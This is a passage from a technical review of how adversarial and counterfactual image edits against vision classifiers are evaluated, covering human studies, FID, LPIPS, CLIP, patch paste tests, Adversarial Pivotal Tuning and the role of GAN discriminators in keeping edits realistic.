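The numbers are only comparable within a column, because perturbations of the same size can look very different depending on the layer. In the last six layers, the robust classifiers required changes 14 to 19 times as large as the ordinary ResNet50 did. In the first six, they required changes only about a third as large. The paper suggests that robust classifiers ignore fine texture and depend more on coarse features, some of which are also unreliable. The robust classifiers were less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 57.9% and 55.5% against 76.2% for the ordinary ResNet50, which may explain part of the difference.

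The layer therefore roughly indicates how coarse a change is, but no particular layer marks where changes stop being meaningful. An artifact can also pass the labeller's check, because a dog with strangely textured fur is still a dog.

### What people can and can't judge

People find it harder to say what changed in a picture than to say whether it still shows a dog, and their answer depends on what they already know. Casper and colleagues made a patch that pushed a classifier towards the label "pufferfish". The patch clearly depicts a crane, and the classifier labels it as a crane when it fills the whole image. But someone who knows the target can also find a pufferfish's colours and patterning in it. A fair test should therefore hide the target label from participants.

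It also helps to test on a network with known faults, so that people's interpretations of the images can be checked against a correct answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50, each linking a trigger to an unrelated class. For example, they relabelled training photographs that contained a fork as "cicada", so that the network learned to associate forks with that class. They then used nine methods to produce images that might reveal the triggers, and asked 1,000 people to pick the real trigger from eight options.

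No single method got people above 50% correct answers, compared with 12.5% for guessing, although methods based on an image generator were among the best. No method revealed the four triggers that were styles applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain. So the classifier may be responding to something that has a name even when people can't name the change. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because networks tend to learn planted faults especially strongly.

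### Trying the edit on another classifier

An edit may seem more likely to contain something real if it also fools a classifier that the optimiser never used. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) uses this idea in its "oracle score", the percentage of edits for which a second classifier gives the same new answer as the first. The paper also proposes a label variation score, which uses a separate classifier for each of several labels and measures how much each prediction changes. Adding makeup to a face may reasonably change the prediction for "wearing lipstick", but it shouldn't change the prediction for "smiling". This score is much more detailed than the oracle score, but it requires a dataset with several labels per image and misses changes to unlabelled attributes.

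Both scores rely on tiny adversarial patterns being specific to one network. In experiments by Hvilshøj and colleagues, realistic edits got better oracle scores than tiny changes. But non-robust features can transfer between networks, and Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that works on both classifiers would wrongly get a good score.

The transfer rate also depends on the strength of the attack. In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) attacked networks that decide whether two photographs show the same person. As a baseline, they ran a standard pixel-level attack on one network and tested the altered images on another. The second network was fooled by 3.2% of the images when the attack had to meet only a loose threshold for a match, and by 53.0% when the threshold was stricter. The noise was presumably no more meaningful under the stricter threshold, so a high transfer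 rate is weak evidence that an edit is semantic.

A low rate doesn't prove much either, because an edit can show a plausible scene and still exploit a mistake that only one classifier makes. Someone testing that classifier may be looking for exactly this kind of edit.

### Distances between images and between sets

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It passes both through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and treats the activations from each set as a bell-shaped cloud. With centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, which describe the shape of each cloud, the distance is

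$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) means that two sets of images are more alike. Researchers often use it to check whether edited images still resemble photographs, but it shares the weaknesses of the Inception classifier it relies on. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) started from random noise and adjusted each image until its Inception activations resembled those of a real photograph. The results still looked like noise, but their FID to ImageNet was only 1.05. Imperceptible changes to the ImageNet photographs also raised the FID between the altered and original sets from 0 to 7,929.

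These were deliberate attacks on Inception, and edits optimised against a different classifier would probably distort FID less. However, Alfarra and colleagues also found that FID gave a better score to a set of StyleGAN2 faces with significant artifacts than to a more natural-looking set. They recommend computing the distance with a robust version of Inception, which was harder to manipulate.

When edits start from real photographs, FID is also strongly biased towards methods that barely alter the original, as *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out. The usual correction, split FID, divides the photographs into two halves and compares the edits of one half with the untouched originals of the other, then does the reverse and averages the results. This way, an edit's resemblance to its own original doesn't improve the score. But a photograph with faint adversarial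 noise is still very similar to a real photograph, so it could also get a good split FID.

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes FID, split FID and the flip ratio, which is the share of edits that receive the intended label. Artifacts can score very well on the flip ratio because the optimiser's objective was to change the label.

LPIPS measures the perceptual distance between two images and can serve as the closeness term. Casper and colleagues used it as a penalty to keep some of their edits subtle. It is useful for that, but a low distance only shows that an edit is close to the original. A film of texture over a bird's wing may have a lower LPIPS distance than a realistic change of pose, which changes much more of the picture. Because LPIPS compares activations, it may also miss some strange textures, as experiments by Lamb and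 colleagues suggested.

CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. A tester can compare the embedding of the edited picture with that of the original, or with that of the words "a photo of a dog". A sharp drop in similarity would suggest that the edit has made the dog unrecognisable. But high similarity is weak evidence that the added texture belongs there, and an optimiser can also exploit CLIP by producing images that score well but look unrealistic, like the bird in *Paint by Word*. Casper and colleagues gave CLIP the same eight-option test as their human participants, and the people did better and more consistently.

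### Pasting the feature into a photograph

Even when people agree on what they see in an edit, the classifier may be responding to something else in the same image. Casper and colleagues developed a way to check. They first optimise a patch to be robust, meaning that it works across many photographs, positions and distortions:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{\text{targ}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

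The optimiser adjusts $\delta$, a change to BigGAN's internal activations. The function $A$ applies a random transformation $t$, such as a rotation, a blur or a shift in colour, to the resulting patch and inserts it into a photograph $x$ at a random location $l$. The first loss is low when the classifier $C$ predicts the target class $y_{\text{targ}}$. The optimiser doesn't control the photograph, the location or the transformation, so the patch can't depend on a coincidence in one image.

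The regularisation loss $L_{\text{reg}}$ always includes total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. For what the team calls disguised patches, which should look like something other than the target class, it can have three more terms:

- BigGAN's pretrained discriminator penalises patches that look fake.
- An entropy term favours patches that a second classifier assigns confidently to one class.
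- A cross-entropy term penalises patches that the second classifier assigns to the target class.

The discriminator may not have made the patches much more realistic. The researchers used the confidence of another classifier, Inception-v3, to estimate how realistic a person would find a patch. By this measure, the full method and a version without the discriminator produced the best patches, though a classifier's confidence is a doubtful measure of realism.

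The team also generated 100 disguised patches, printed the ten that did best and photographed each one beside nine objects. The classifier's average confidence in the target class was 31%, with wide variation. This shows that the patches still work when printed and seen from different viewpoints, but a robust patch could contain a pattern that influences the classifier and that nobody can name.

The researchers looked through the patches for anything that resembled a natural object. Patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained colourful balls, which suggested that the classifier associates a bee plus colourful balls with "fly". The researchers tested this hypothesis by pasting an ordinary picture of a traffic light into photographs of bees. In one photograph, the classifier's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

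This is strong evidence because no optimiser had altered the traffic light's pixels. Any hidden pattern the optimiser had put into the generated patch was gone, but the coloured circles remained. The patches behind these paste tests came from the basic objective, with total variation but without the three extra terms, so no discriminator helped make them interpretable.

The published examples are the six most successful of 50 bee photographs, so they don't show how often the trick works. The follow-up, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), gives overall rates and replaces the person who looks for matching objects with an automatic search. The search starts with generated patches, again made without a discriminator, and compares the classifier's internal activations for them with those for 265,457 natural images.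 It takes the 300 closest matches, excluding any image for which the classifier ranks the target class in its top ten. It then pastes each match into 50 photographs and keeps the ten matches that raise the target class's score most.

The team tried this on pairs of classes that the classifier often confuses, and on pairs that combine an item of clothing with a traffic-related object, such as a fire engine. They define a patch's success rate as the share of photographs that the classifier assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the share without it.

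| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs with a patch that worked on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

In a control experiment on similar classes, patches cut from pictures of the target class reached the 50% mark 10.4% of the time. The natural patches found by the search were therefore somewhat less effective than pieces of the target object. Some of the natural patches also showed features of the target class that the filter had missed. For instance, the classifier mistook hippopotamuses for Indian elephants when the search pasted in African elephants, which look similar.

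In the clothing results, the generated patches usually fooled the classifier on more than half of the photographs, but the natural patches almost never did. The search may have missed good natural matches, or the image collection may not have contained them. But many generated patches probably also owed part of their effect to patterns that no natural object shares, so a patch can remind a person of a familiar object and still work mainly as an artifact.

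A successful paste doesn't always identify the feature either. In an attack that made one breed of dog look like another, the natural patches shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell which of these mattered. To find out, a tester would have to paste in images that contain one feature without the others.

This test doesn't work for edits that can't be cut out and pasted into another picture, such as a change in pose or lighting, a missing wheel, or a different style across the whole image. Dunn's volcano, with its darker sky and flatter slope, would need a different test, such as comparing real photographs with and without each change.

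### Choosing the attributes in advance

A researcher can decide before the optimisation what the optimiser may change, instead of trying to name the change afterwards. *SemanticAdv* does this for faces, using 17 attributes that mostly concern expression and hair colour. Its generator, StarGAN, produces a reconstruction of a face with its original attributes $c$ and a version with one attribute changed, $c^{\text{new}}$. The attack searches for a mixture of the two that the target network accepts as a particular other person.

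Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of mixture. One blends the attribute values using a single number, so it can only make the hair more or less blond, for example. The other blends the generator's internal activations, using a separate number for every position and channel:

$$f^* = \beta \odot G_{\text{enc}}(x, c) + (1-\beta) \odot G_{\text{enc}}(x, c^{\text{new}})$$

$G_{\text{enc}}$ is the first part of the generator. Each entry of $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. A smoothness penalty discourages sudden changes between neighbouring positions.

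On one of the networks, changing the attribute value alone succeeded 0.08% of the time, while blending the activations succeeded 100% of the time at the best layers. Almost all the effect of an edit labelled "blond hair" therefore comes from the way the optimiser mixed thousands of activations. The attack had a hard target, since changing someone's hair colour rarely makes them look like a specific other person. Still, the comparison resembles the paste test, because it applies the named change without the optimised pattern.

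Restricting the search has the advantages that every result comes with a label and that the changes are mostly in the part of the face the attribute concerns, whereas pixel-level noise covers the whole image. In a user study, 77 participants selected the *SemanticAdv* images as reasonable-looking in 39.1% of trials, compared with 30.3% for the pixel-level attack. Random guessing would give 50%.

Labels also let researchers compare attributes. Under a strict matching threshold, edits to hair colour or skin succeeded more often than edits to local shapes, such as a slightly open mouth. Qiu and colleagues take this to mean that the networks are more robust to changes in local shape than to changes in colour. The difference may also arise because an attribute covering most of the face gives the optimiser more activations to adjust.

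The restriction also excludes any failure that nobody thought to list. For example, a list of attributes for bees would be very unlikely to include colourful balls. The restriction also requires training images labelled for every attribute.

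## How much does a frozen discriminator help?

A frozen discriminator probably helps keep edits realistic, but the most direct evidence is a comparison on seven images, in which edits made without the discriminator were much less similar to the original photographs. Adversarial Pivotal Tuning, the method used in that comparison, changes a classifier's prediction far less often than an ordinary pixel attack does, and some of its successful edits show no change that a person could name. The discriminator was also not trained on edits made to fool a classifier, so its score for such an edit is partly extrapolation.

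### Adversarial Pivotal Tuning in two steps

Christensen and colleagues start with an ImageNet photograph that the target classifier labels correctly. The first step, inversion, searches for a style code $w$ and noise $n$ with which the unaltered StyleGAN-XL reproduces the photograph $x$:

$$\min_{w,\,n} \; L_{\text{LPIPS}}\big(x,\, G(w, n; \theta)\big) + \lambda_n L_n(n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, LPIPS is the perceptual distance, and $L_n$ is a penalty that keeps the noise from storing details of the picture. The search runs for 1,000 iterations, and the code it ends on, $w_p$, is the "pivot" in the method's name.

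The second step fixes the pivot and the noise and adjusts the generator's weights instead. It minimises

$$L_{\text{APT}} = L_{\text{rec}} + 0.01\, L_{\text{CE}} + 0.005\, L_{\text{PG}}$$

The edited image should stay close to the photograph, make the classifier give a wrong answer, and look real to the discriminator. The small factors don't show how much each term matters, because the three losses have different scales.

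- The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ combines LPIPS with a tenth of the pixel distance between the photograph and the edit. It also limits side effects. At each iteration, the method picks a code near the pivot, draws its image with the old and new weights, and penalises any difference between the two.
- The fooling loss $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy with respect to a wrong class picked at random. Christensen and colleagues found this more stable than simply pushing the classifier away from the correct class.
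- The realism loss is $L_{\text{PG}} = \sum_l \log\big(1 - D_l(G(w_p, n; \theta))\big)$. StyleGAN-XL comes with several discriminators $D_l$, and the loss falls as they score the edit as more real. Their own weights stay fixed throughout.

The optimisation stops when the distance between the photograph and the edit reaches a set limit $d$. A limit of 0.2 kept the object's class the same. Limits of 0.3 and 0.4 allowed more varied edits, such as a butterfly without antennae, but the pictures lost detail. Each edit takes about five minutes.

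Many of the published edits are easy to describe. The method removed a mantis's eye, changed the type of a race car, recoloured a crab's tail and erased the writing on a spacecraft. But Christensen and colleagues also show an edit that changes the classifier's prediction with no clear visible manipulation. That edit is probably an artifact, even though it passed the frozen discriminator.

As in early GAN training, the realism loss gives almost no gradient for images that the discriminator confidently rejects, so it barely corrects the edits that most need it. This may matter less here, because the optimisation starts from a fairly good reconstruction.

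### The comparison on seven images

Christensen and colleagues removed each of the three terms in turn to see what it contributed, comparing the CLIP embeddings of the edits with those of the originals. They also tried a version that kept all three terms but adjusted only the latent code.

| Version | CLIP similarity to the original (mean and standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| All terms | 91.6 ± 1.6 |
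| No fooling loss | 92.9 ± 1.2 |
| No reconstruction loss | 87.1 ± 3 |
| No discriminator | 71.0 ± 4.7 |
| All terms, only the latent code moves | 63.9 ± 5.1 |

Removing the discriminator lowered the similarity by about 20 points, more than four times the larger of the two standard deviations, so the effect is unlikely to be chance for these images. But they are only the seven images that illustrate the comparison in a figure, too few to represent a thousand classes. CLIP similarity also doesn't measure realism. The paper's only evidence about realism is the researchers' own observation that image quality was worse without the discriminator.

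Surprisingly, removing the discriminator harmed the edits more than removing the reconstruction loss, which is meant to keep them close to the photograph. This may be because LPIPS does not penalise some strange textures that the discriminator does.

The version in the last row of the table also had the discriminator, but its edits were the least similar of all. Christensen and colleagues describe its results as losing the original class. A discriminator can't prevent this by itself, since a picture of a different animal can also look real. In this comparison, the choice of what to adjust mattered at least as much as the discriminator.

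Casper and colleagues' results with adversarial patches are less encouraging, since BigGAN's discriminator made little difference to the patches' estimated realism. But those patches are meant to stand out from the surrounding photograph, while Adversarial Pivotal Tuning redraws the whole picture.

### Realistic edits change fewer answers

The main target was PRIME-ResNet50, a classifier trained on heavily altered images to withstand blur, noise and similar damage. It correctly classified 77.1% of 3,000 ordinary photographs and 57.7% of the edited versions. (One table in the published paper gives 54.0%, but the other tables and the 19.4-point drop reported in the text agree with 57.7%.) Two attacks that add noise to the pixels lowered accuracy much further. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed limit, reduced it to 2.4%, and SSAH reduced it to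 0.7%.

Accuracy understates the effect of the edits, because many of them lowered the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class without changing its prediction. On average, that probability fell from 69.7% to 23.4%.

These figures don't measure how much the discriminator reduces an edit's ability to fool the classifier. Adversarial Pivotal Tuning differs from PGD in nearly every respect, including what it adjusts and when it stops, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect. In the seven-image comparison, every version that included the fooling loss changed the classifier's prediction on all seven images, so any reduction couldn't show up.

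The linear example from earlier shows why there should be a cost. There, an edit had to raise a score by 4, using one visible attribute with weight 1 and 10,000 faint textures with weight 0.02 each. Suppose that a discriminator now adds a penalty $\lambda$ on every texture coordinate, so that the optimiser minimises

$$(\Delta v)^2 + (1 + \lambda) \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} (\Delta t_i)^2$$

while still raising the score by 4. The best edit moves each coordinate in proportion to its weight divided by its cost. Each texture therefore moves $0.02/(1+\lambda)$ for every unit that the attribute moves, and together the textures contribute $10{,}000 \times 0.02^2/(1+\lambda) = 4/(1+\lambda)$ for every point from the attribute. The visible attribute's share of the score change is then

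$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{4}{1+\lambda}}$$

The table's last column shows how far the score would move if a distance limit shrank each edit to the length of the first one.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Share from the visible attribute | Length of edit | Score change at length 1.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.79 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 56% | 2.39 | 3.0 |
| 39 | 91% | 3.64 | 2.0 |

A strong enough penalty turns an edit that is mostly texture into one that is mostly a visible change. But the visible change moves the classifier's score less efficiently, so the edit has to be about twice as long. Under a fixed distance limit, the edit produces only half of the required change in score, and the classifier's prediction stays the same. Adversarial Pivotal Tuning has such a limit, which may partly explain why it fails on most photographs.

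The example assumes that the discriminator penalises every texture equally. If it misses even a small group of textures, the optimiser can shift towards them.

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, measured the conflict between realism and fooling a classifier. They trained a generator on an ordinary GAN loss combined with a loss for fooling a fixed classifier. Their discriminator kept learning instead of being frozen, but the generator had the same two objectives as it would with a frozen one. At each step, they compared the directions of the two gradients on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Two random directions in such a large space would almost always score within 0.001 of zero. When the generator started from random weights, the score drifted towards −1, meaning that steps towards fooling the classifier increasingly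 led away from realism.

Starting from a trained generator reduced the conflict considerably, but the fooling loss still tended to dominate. The share of misclassified images quickly rose to almost 100%, and the images became noticeably unrealistic.

In response, Dunn and colleagues reshaped the loss so that the generator gained little from an image the classifier already got wrong. They also introduced an "attack rate", the probability that a training step includes the fooling loss. The other steps only improve realism. A lower attack rate gives more realistic images but fewer successful attacks, so researchers can adjust it to choose the trade-off they want.

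On ImageNet, Dunn and colleagues retrained BigGAN this way, and its images fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time within 40 steps. Targeting one particular wrong class was harder, typically taking about 100 steps for more than a tenth of the images to succeed. The Inception Score, a common measure of the quality and variety of generated images, typically fell from 70 to 12. Because the score relies on a classifier's predictions, some of this fall may reflect successful fooling rather than worse images. The team speculates that much longer training would let the discriminator restore some of the lost realism.

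### How the edits looked to people

Christensen and colleagues tested 40 of their edits on 25 people. Participants correctly named the object in 90% of the edits and 95% of the real photographs, a difference of only two images. When an earlier method was applied to the same generator, participants correctly named the object in 42.5% of its pixel-based edits and 12.5% of its latent-code edits.

In another part of the study, participants saw the original and its class before judging the edit. For 38 of the 40 edits, most of them agreed that the class was unchanged, and the classifier misclassified 13 of those 38. So about a third of the 40 edits met the full definition of an adversarial edit, although with so few images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

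Participants in the study also rated how realistic the edits looked, giving an average of 3.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without ratings of real photographs for comparison, it's hard to know whether that is good. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, makes this comparison for other attacks whose creators claimed that people couldn't see the changes. In all six tests, people rated real images as more realistic than altered ones, by more than the margin the researchers allowed for a change to count as imperceptible.

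Christensen and colleagues also report FID, the distance between two sets of images as measured by a network's activations.

| Sets compared | FID |
|---|---|
| Photographs and their own edits | 19.87 |
| Edits and other real photographs from the training set | 23.72 |
| Original photographs and other real photographs from the training set | 25.99 |

The first number is low almost by construction, since the method keeps each edit close to its original.

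The other two rows make a fairer comparison, but they show the edits as slightly closer to the training photographs than real images are, while the paper's text describes them as slightly further away. The edits are unlikely to be more realistic than real photographs. StyleGAN-XL learned from the training set, which may make its images more similar to those photographs, and FID is unreliable for sets of only 3,000 images. The scores do separate Adversarial Pivotal Tuning from the earlier method, whose edits scored 61.62 and 92.86 against the training photographs.

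### Transfer and fine-tuning

The edits lowered the accuracy of classifiers that the optimiser had never used. Those made against PRIME-ResNet50 reduced its accuracy by 19 points and that of nine other classifiers by between 10 and 22 points. Christensen and colleagues made a second set against FAN-VIT, a vision transformer known for its robustness, whose accuracy fell from 83.6% to 62.0%. Four of the seven other classifiers tested on that set lost more accuracy than FAN-VIT did.

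This is odd for an attack tailored to one classifier. Perhaps the edits change something all classifiers rely on, whether a visible part or a shared non-robust feature. Or perhaps redrawing a photograph with StyleGAN-XL makes it harder to classify, with or without a fooling loss. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to run the whole method without the fooling loss on the same 3,000 photographs and test every classifier on the results.

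The only such control is in the seven-image comparison, where one of the seven images still fooled the classifier without the fooling loss. (A caption in the paper gives the count as all but one, but the main text is clear and more plausible.) One in seven is compatible with a true rate of under 1% or over 50%, so the sample is too small to show how much of the accuracy loss comes from redrawing alone.

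The edits do seem to differ from pixel noise. PGD noise alone fooled two other classifiers 13.6% and 35.2% of the time. Combining it with the edits roughly doubled those rates, to 32.0% and 65.3%. If both attacks had exploited the same weaknesses, combining them should have helped less.

If the edits showed the classifier plausible variations that it handles badly, training on them should help. Christensen and colleagues edited 50,000 training images and fine-tuned PRIME-ResNet50 on them. The updated classifier's accuracy on new edits made against it was 60.2%, up from 57.7%. Fine-tuning on PGD images instead lowered accuracy to 51.2%, and a mixture of edits, PGD images and SSAH images gave 56.5%. The 2.5-point gain is real but modest, and it doesn't show which aspect of the edits the classifier learned from.

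None of these results shows that the visible change caused the wrong answer. A tester could check this, much as in the paste test, by removing the mantis's eye from the original photograph with ordinary editing software and seeing whether the classifier makes the same mistake.

### Training never included these edits

*StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) describes eight discriminators trained to separate photographs from the generator's own output. They work on activations instead of pixels. Two networks already trained to classify images, one convolutional and one a vision transformer, turn each image into activations. Fixed random layers then mix these activations so that the discriminators can't rely on only a few features.

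During that training, the generator was trained to produce convincing pictures of each class. This did not reward covering a dog with the faint texture of a sundial, so it did not push the discriminators to learn that such a texture is fake. Adversarial Pivotal Tuning then changes the generator's weights to fool a classifier, which lets it produce images that the old generator never would. As the formula for the best discriminator showed, training determines the score only for images that the data or the old generator could yield. For an edit unlike either, the score depends on how the discriminator happens to extrapolate.

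If the old generator had matched its training photographs perfectly, its discriminator would do no better than chance at telling generated images from photographs, and would give an optimiser no guidance towards realism. Real generators fall short of this, so their discriminators have still learned something useful, but much of it is specific to one generator's flaws.

Goodfellow and colleagues warned in the original GAN paper against training the generator for long without updating the discriminator. Their concern was that the generator would turn many codes into the same image, which is a different failure with a similar cause. While the discriminator is still training, images that it scores too highly soon appear among its examples of fakes, so it can learn to score them lower. Once it is frozen, the generator can keep producing whatever scores best.

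Adversarial Pivotal Tuning limits this danger by starting near a real photograph and stopping early. A discriminator's score is more reliable for small changes to familiar images than for large ones. Staying close to the photograph therefore helps keep the score reliable as well as preserving the dog's identity, and it may account for some of the realism in the results.

Because the discriminators stay fixed, they can also be combined with a different generator. Christensen and colleagues replaced StyleGAN-XL with a diffusion model, and participants named the object correctly in 85% of its edits. The mismatch is even larger here, because the discriminators were trained to recognise the flaws of a GAN, and a diffusion model has different ones. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes how later attacks have increasingly relied on diffusion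 models. For example, DiffAttack alters the latent code of an inverted photograph, and AdvDiff uses a classifier to steer the steps that turn noise into an image.

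## How have discriminators been trained to catch adversarial artifacts?

Most researchers train the discriminator alongside the generator and use the generator's edits as its examples of fakes. This should help, because the discriminator learns from the kind of image it has to judge. The clearest support comes from a study of text, in which removing the discriminators cut the share of valid adversarial examples from 75% to 15%. Comparisons on images mostly measured how often edits fooled the classifier, which is a poor measure of artifacts. Other settings, such as gradient penalties, change the gradient that reaches the generator. Researchers devised most of them to stabilise GAN training, and their effect on adversarial edits is largely untested.

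### What counts as real and what counts as fake

A discriminator's training depends on which images researchers label as real or fake and whether they also give it a class for each image. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which trains a generator to take an image and output a perturbation to add to it. Its discriminator is trained with the original images labeled as real and the perturbed ones as fake. *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhao, 2020) used a similar design for counterfactual edits. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) also gave the discriminator the class that each edit should show.

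Two other designs depart further from an ordinary GAN. *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers* (Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2023) merges the discriminator with the classifier. *IMAGINE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) adjusts pixels directly instead of using a generator, and trains a discriminator on a single reference image.

| Method | Real examples | Fake examples | Class information | When the discriminator learns |
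|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN (Xiao and colleagues) | Original images | The same images with a perturbation | None as input | Throughout the generator's training |
| Dunn and colleagues | Training images | Images from the retrained generator | Intended class as input | Throughout |
| Zhao | Training images | Edited images | An extra output predicts the class | Throughout |
| Mertes and colleagues | Training images | Edited images | Intended class as input | Throughout |
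| Bischof and colleagues | Training images, by class | Edited images | The same network also classifies | One or two updates per generator update |
| IMAGINE (Wang and colleagues) | Patches of one reference image | Patches of the image being optimised | None | In the second half of each optimisation |

### Training on the edits themselves

AdvGAN's objective has the same three parts as most generator-based edits:

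$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

The three loss terms cover, in order, fooling the classifier, realism and the size of the perturbation. For the realism term, Xiao and colleagues used a least-squares loss, in which the generator minimises $(D(x')-1)^2$. Unlike the realism loss in Adversarial Pivotal Tuning, this loss has a larger gradient with respect to the discriminator's score $D(x')$ the further that score is from 1.

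On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, AdvGAN fooled the classifier 98.3% of the time with the discriminator and 91.1% without it, under the same cap on the perturbation. This is surprising because a realism term should restrict the search and make fooling harder. The discriminator may have made training more stable, but the experiment doesn't test that or measure realism.

In a separate study of realism, the team made AdvGAN edits of 100 photographs, all of which fooled the target classifier, and showed 50 people pairs of originals and edits. People chose the edit as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. But no pixel value could change by more than 0.01, or about two or three of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file if values run from 0 to 1. Most people would probably miss such a small change whether or not a discriminator had helped to shape it.

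The AdvGAN experiments also give a cleaner test of whether a network should keep learning from the newest edits, although the network tested was a copy of the target classifier, not the discriminator. When the attacker couldn't see inside the target, Xiao and colleagues trained a copy on its outputs and attacked the copy. One version of the copy learned only from ordinary images, while another also kept learning from the target's outputs on the generator's latest perturbed images. Updating the copy this way raised the attack's success rate against the real target from 30.7% to 93.4% for one digit classifier, and from 10.3% to 78.5% for a classifier of small colour images. So a network that has never seen adversarial edits can model their effects poorly even if it does well on ordinary images, and a discriminator probably has the same weakness.

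### Removing the discriminator

In *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*, Merrigan and Smeaton (2021) trained a GAN related to AdvGAN to alter photographs so that a face recogniser no longer identifies the person. They then retrained the generator without its discriminator.

| | With discriminator | Without discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the target recogniser | 98% | 98% |
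| Fooled a recogniser not used in training | 99% | 97% |
| Fooled the target after blurring | 87% | 59% |
| Training time per pass through the data | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |

(The paper's text gives 96% for the version with a discriminator, but that figure matches a different model in its table.)

Merrigan and Smeaton conclude that fooling the recogniser doesn't require a discriminator when the changes to each pixel are small. The blurring result suggests that the discriminator may still have had an effect. Blurring removes fine detail, so the edits made without a discriminator may have relied more on fine texture. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and removing the discriminator also allowed a higher learning rate, so the difference may have another cause.

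The researchers also checked whether the discriminator could recognise the edits, and it scored every image at about 0.5, edited or not. They infer that it hadn't learned to detect the edits and so couldn't train the generator to hide them. That may be right, but the best possible discriminator would also return 0.5 if the generator matched the real data perfectly. A test would be to freeze the generator, train a new discriminator on its edits, and see whether it does better than chance.

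As the limit on pixel changes rose, the results without a discriminator quickly got worse. This fits the argument in *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) that the discriminator may be redundant as long as perturbations are tiny. The paper also objects more generally that training against a discriminator makes edits hard for the discriminator to detect, but that people may see artifacts it misses.

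Some visible artifacts in the face experiments came from the generator's design rather than from the recogniser. An early version of the generator used transposed convolutions, a common way of enlarging an image inside a network, which left a tiled pattern. Merrigan and Smeaton fixed this by changing how the generator enlarged images. A discriminator might have learned to penalise the pattern, but removing the cause was simpler.

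A study of text provides a more informative comparison. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) trains a generator to write film reviews that a classifier mislabels. It compares training with and without discriminators that push the output towards real reviews.

| Collection of reviews | Discriminators | Fooled the classifier | Valid examples |
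|---|---|---|---|
| RT | Yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| RT | No | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB | Yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB | No | 94.3% | 12% |

The easiest way to get a positive review labelled negative is to insert a word such as "bad", but this may make the review negative, in which case the classifier is correct. The discriminators discouraged this shortcut and lowered the fooling rate by at most four points. Judged by the fooling rate alone, they would seem to have done almost nothing. The AdvGAN and face-recognition comparisons report only the fooling rate, so they could have missed a similar effect. However, a changed word is always visible, so the result probably applies better to large image edits than to faint noise.

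Dunn and colleagues, who retrained a whole GAN to fool a classifier, asked people to judge the images. About 80% of the digits made to fool a classifier with provable resistance to small perturbations still showed the intended digit. Other participants tried to pick out the one generated digit among ten and failed about 50% of the time, compared with the 90% expected if the generated digits had been completely realistic. Continued training of the discriminator therefore left defects that people could see, even in very simple images.

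The team also compared their results with those of *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), whose attack searches the latent codes of a fixed GAN. When people chose the more realistic of two digits, they picked the retrained generator's digit over a real one 24% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the fixed GAN's. The comparison gives no sign that co-training has a large advantage, but the attacks differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

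### Did the discriminator prevent adversarial examples in Zhao's method?

Zhao claims most directly that a co-trained discriminator solves the problem of adversarial artifacts. The method trains one generator to turn an image into any other class by adding a change to it. The target classifier stays fixed, and its loss rewards edits that it assigns to the new class. Other losses keep the change small and train the generator to reverse it. Zhao notes that this could produce adversarial examples but reports that it did not. Zhao suggests this is because the generator keeps its output close to natural images and the discriminator makes the classifier hard to fool.

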